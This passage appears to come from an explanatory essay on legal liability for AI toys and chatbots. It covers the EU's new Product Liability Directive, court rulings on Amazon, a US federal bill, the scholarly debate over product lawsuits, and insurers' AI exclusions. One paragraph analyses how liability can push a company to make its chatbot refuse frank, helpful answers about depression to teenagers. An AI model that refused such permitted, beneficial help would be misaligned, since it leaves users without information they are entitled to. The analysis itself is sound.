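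### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. It goes further than Adam's Law on several of the problems that reduce *L*.

| Problem | What the directive does |
|---|---|
| Doubt about whether software is a product | Counts software, including AI, as a product |
| Changes after the sale | Holds the maker responsible for defects in updates it controls |
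| Hard proof | Lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and presume a defect or its effect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult |
| Makers outside the EU | Makes the importer or the maker's EU representative liable, and failing those the company that stores and ships the product |
| Harm to the mind | Covers medically recognized psychological damage |

The second row deals with a difficulty that Pendley, a trial lawyer, raises about AI toys. Product cases usually involve reconstructing what a product was like when it left the maker's control, but an AI toy may never fully leave that control. The disclosure rule could also encourage companies to document a model's earlier versions.

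A European family would still struggle in some cases. It must first produce enough evidence to make its claim plausible. A leak of a child's recordings supports a claim under the directive only if it causes a kind of damage the directive covers, and a child's ordinary sadness over a lost toy doesn't count because it isn't medically recognized damage. The family's protection also depends on how its country writes the directive into national law.

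### Marketplaces and federal bills

American courts disagree about whether a marketplace must pay for another seller's defective product. In 2020 a California appeals court held Amazon strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded, because Amazon had stored and shipped the battery and taken the payment. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that Amazon wasn't strictly liable for a remote control whose battery a toddler had swallowed. Amazon had shipped the remote but never owned it, so it wasn't the seller under Texas law.

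Making marketplaces liable would add a defendant that can pay and can find out who is behind each brand. In the importer's case, a court could make Amazon pay the whole $5 million, so Amazon would have a reason to demand the $20,000 of security before listing the bear. It might also stop listing small brands, because checking each one costs more than its sales are worth.

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue the developers in federal court. It would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights and require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States. Naming an agent would make a foreign developer easier to sue but wouldn't give a court any assets to seize. The bill does not appear to have become law.

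### The case against relying on lawsuits

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that, for many widely sold products, the costs of lawsuits may exceed their benefits. In their view, lawsuits may add little safety because buyers avoid dangerous products and regulators set standards. They estimated that legal expenses come to at least about a dollar for each dollar an injured person receives. The studies they reviewed, of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, had not shown that liability reduced accidents.

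Their estimate can reverse the gain from liability in the safety model. With an *L* of 0.25, a seller pays $6 in damages per toy on average. Another $6 of legal expenses raises the total cost from $28 to $34, a dollar more than with no liability. But sellers pay part of those expenses themselves, which gives them another reason to avoid harm. If a seller expects to pay half, it raises safety to 0.5, and the total cost is $31.25. Modest liability then still lowers the total cost, but by less than in the first table.

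John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that Polinsky and Shavell had underrated the evidence that lawsuits improve safety, and that people wronged by a company deserve a way to hold it to account. Polinsky and Shavell's own reasoning supports lawsuits more strongly for AI toys than for cars. They thought liability was more useful where buyers and regulators put less pressure on companies to make products safe. Parents can't observe most of what makes an AI toy safe, and the CPSC doesn't evaluate emotional harm. Their argument against liability is stronger for a chatbot as famous as ChatGPT, which journalists and officials watch closely.

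Companies may also become too cautious. Suppose a chatbot's frank answer about depression is worth $10 to each of 999 teenagers but does $5,000 of harm to another. Answering does $4,990 more good than harm. But if the company earns $1 from each of the 1,000 conversations, it will refuse to answer once *L* is above 0.2, because it pays for the harm but receives little of the benefit. When California's governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, he worried that its restrictions could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. Character.AI's decision two weeks later shows that a company may choose to exclude minors entirely.

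Careful rules can reduce this danger. Adam's Law requires "reasonable measures" and doesn't make a company liable for every bad reply. It also expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, bullying and neglect. A company that wants to keep talking with teenagers could show a court its tests and crisis protocol. Rules about age checks, session limits or retained memory are also easier to defend against free-speech challenges than rules that forbid a subject. No appeals court decided in Garcia's case whether chatbot output is speech, so companies can raise that defense again.

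### Whether insurers will charge for danger

Insurers could pass the threat of lawsuits on to small sellers by charging careless ones higher premiums. Some are trying to avoid the risk instead. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies excluding claims related to AI, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026, including one for product liability. Others want to cover the risk. Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses AI systems and sells policies against their failures, mainly to businesses.

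Insurance gives a seller a reason to take care only if the policy is large enough and its price depends on how careful the seller is. The small importer had a 1 percent chance each year of a $5 million breach, which it could prevent for $20,000. Under a $1 million policy that covered the breach, the insurer would expect to pay at most $10,000 a year in claims, so even a discount of that full amount wouldn't persuade the importer to spend $20,000 on security. The policy would have to cover more than $2 million for the discount to exceed that expense. And if Amazon asks only for proof of liability insurance, the importer could present a valid policy that excludes any harm caused by what its bear says.
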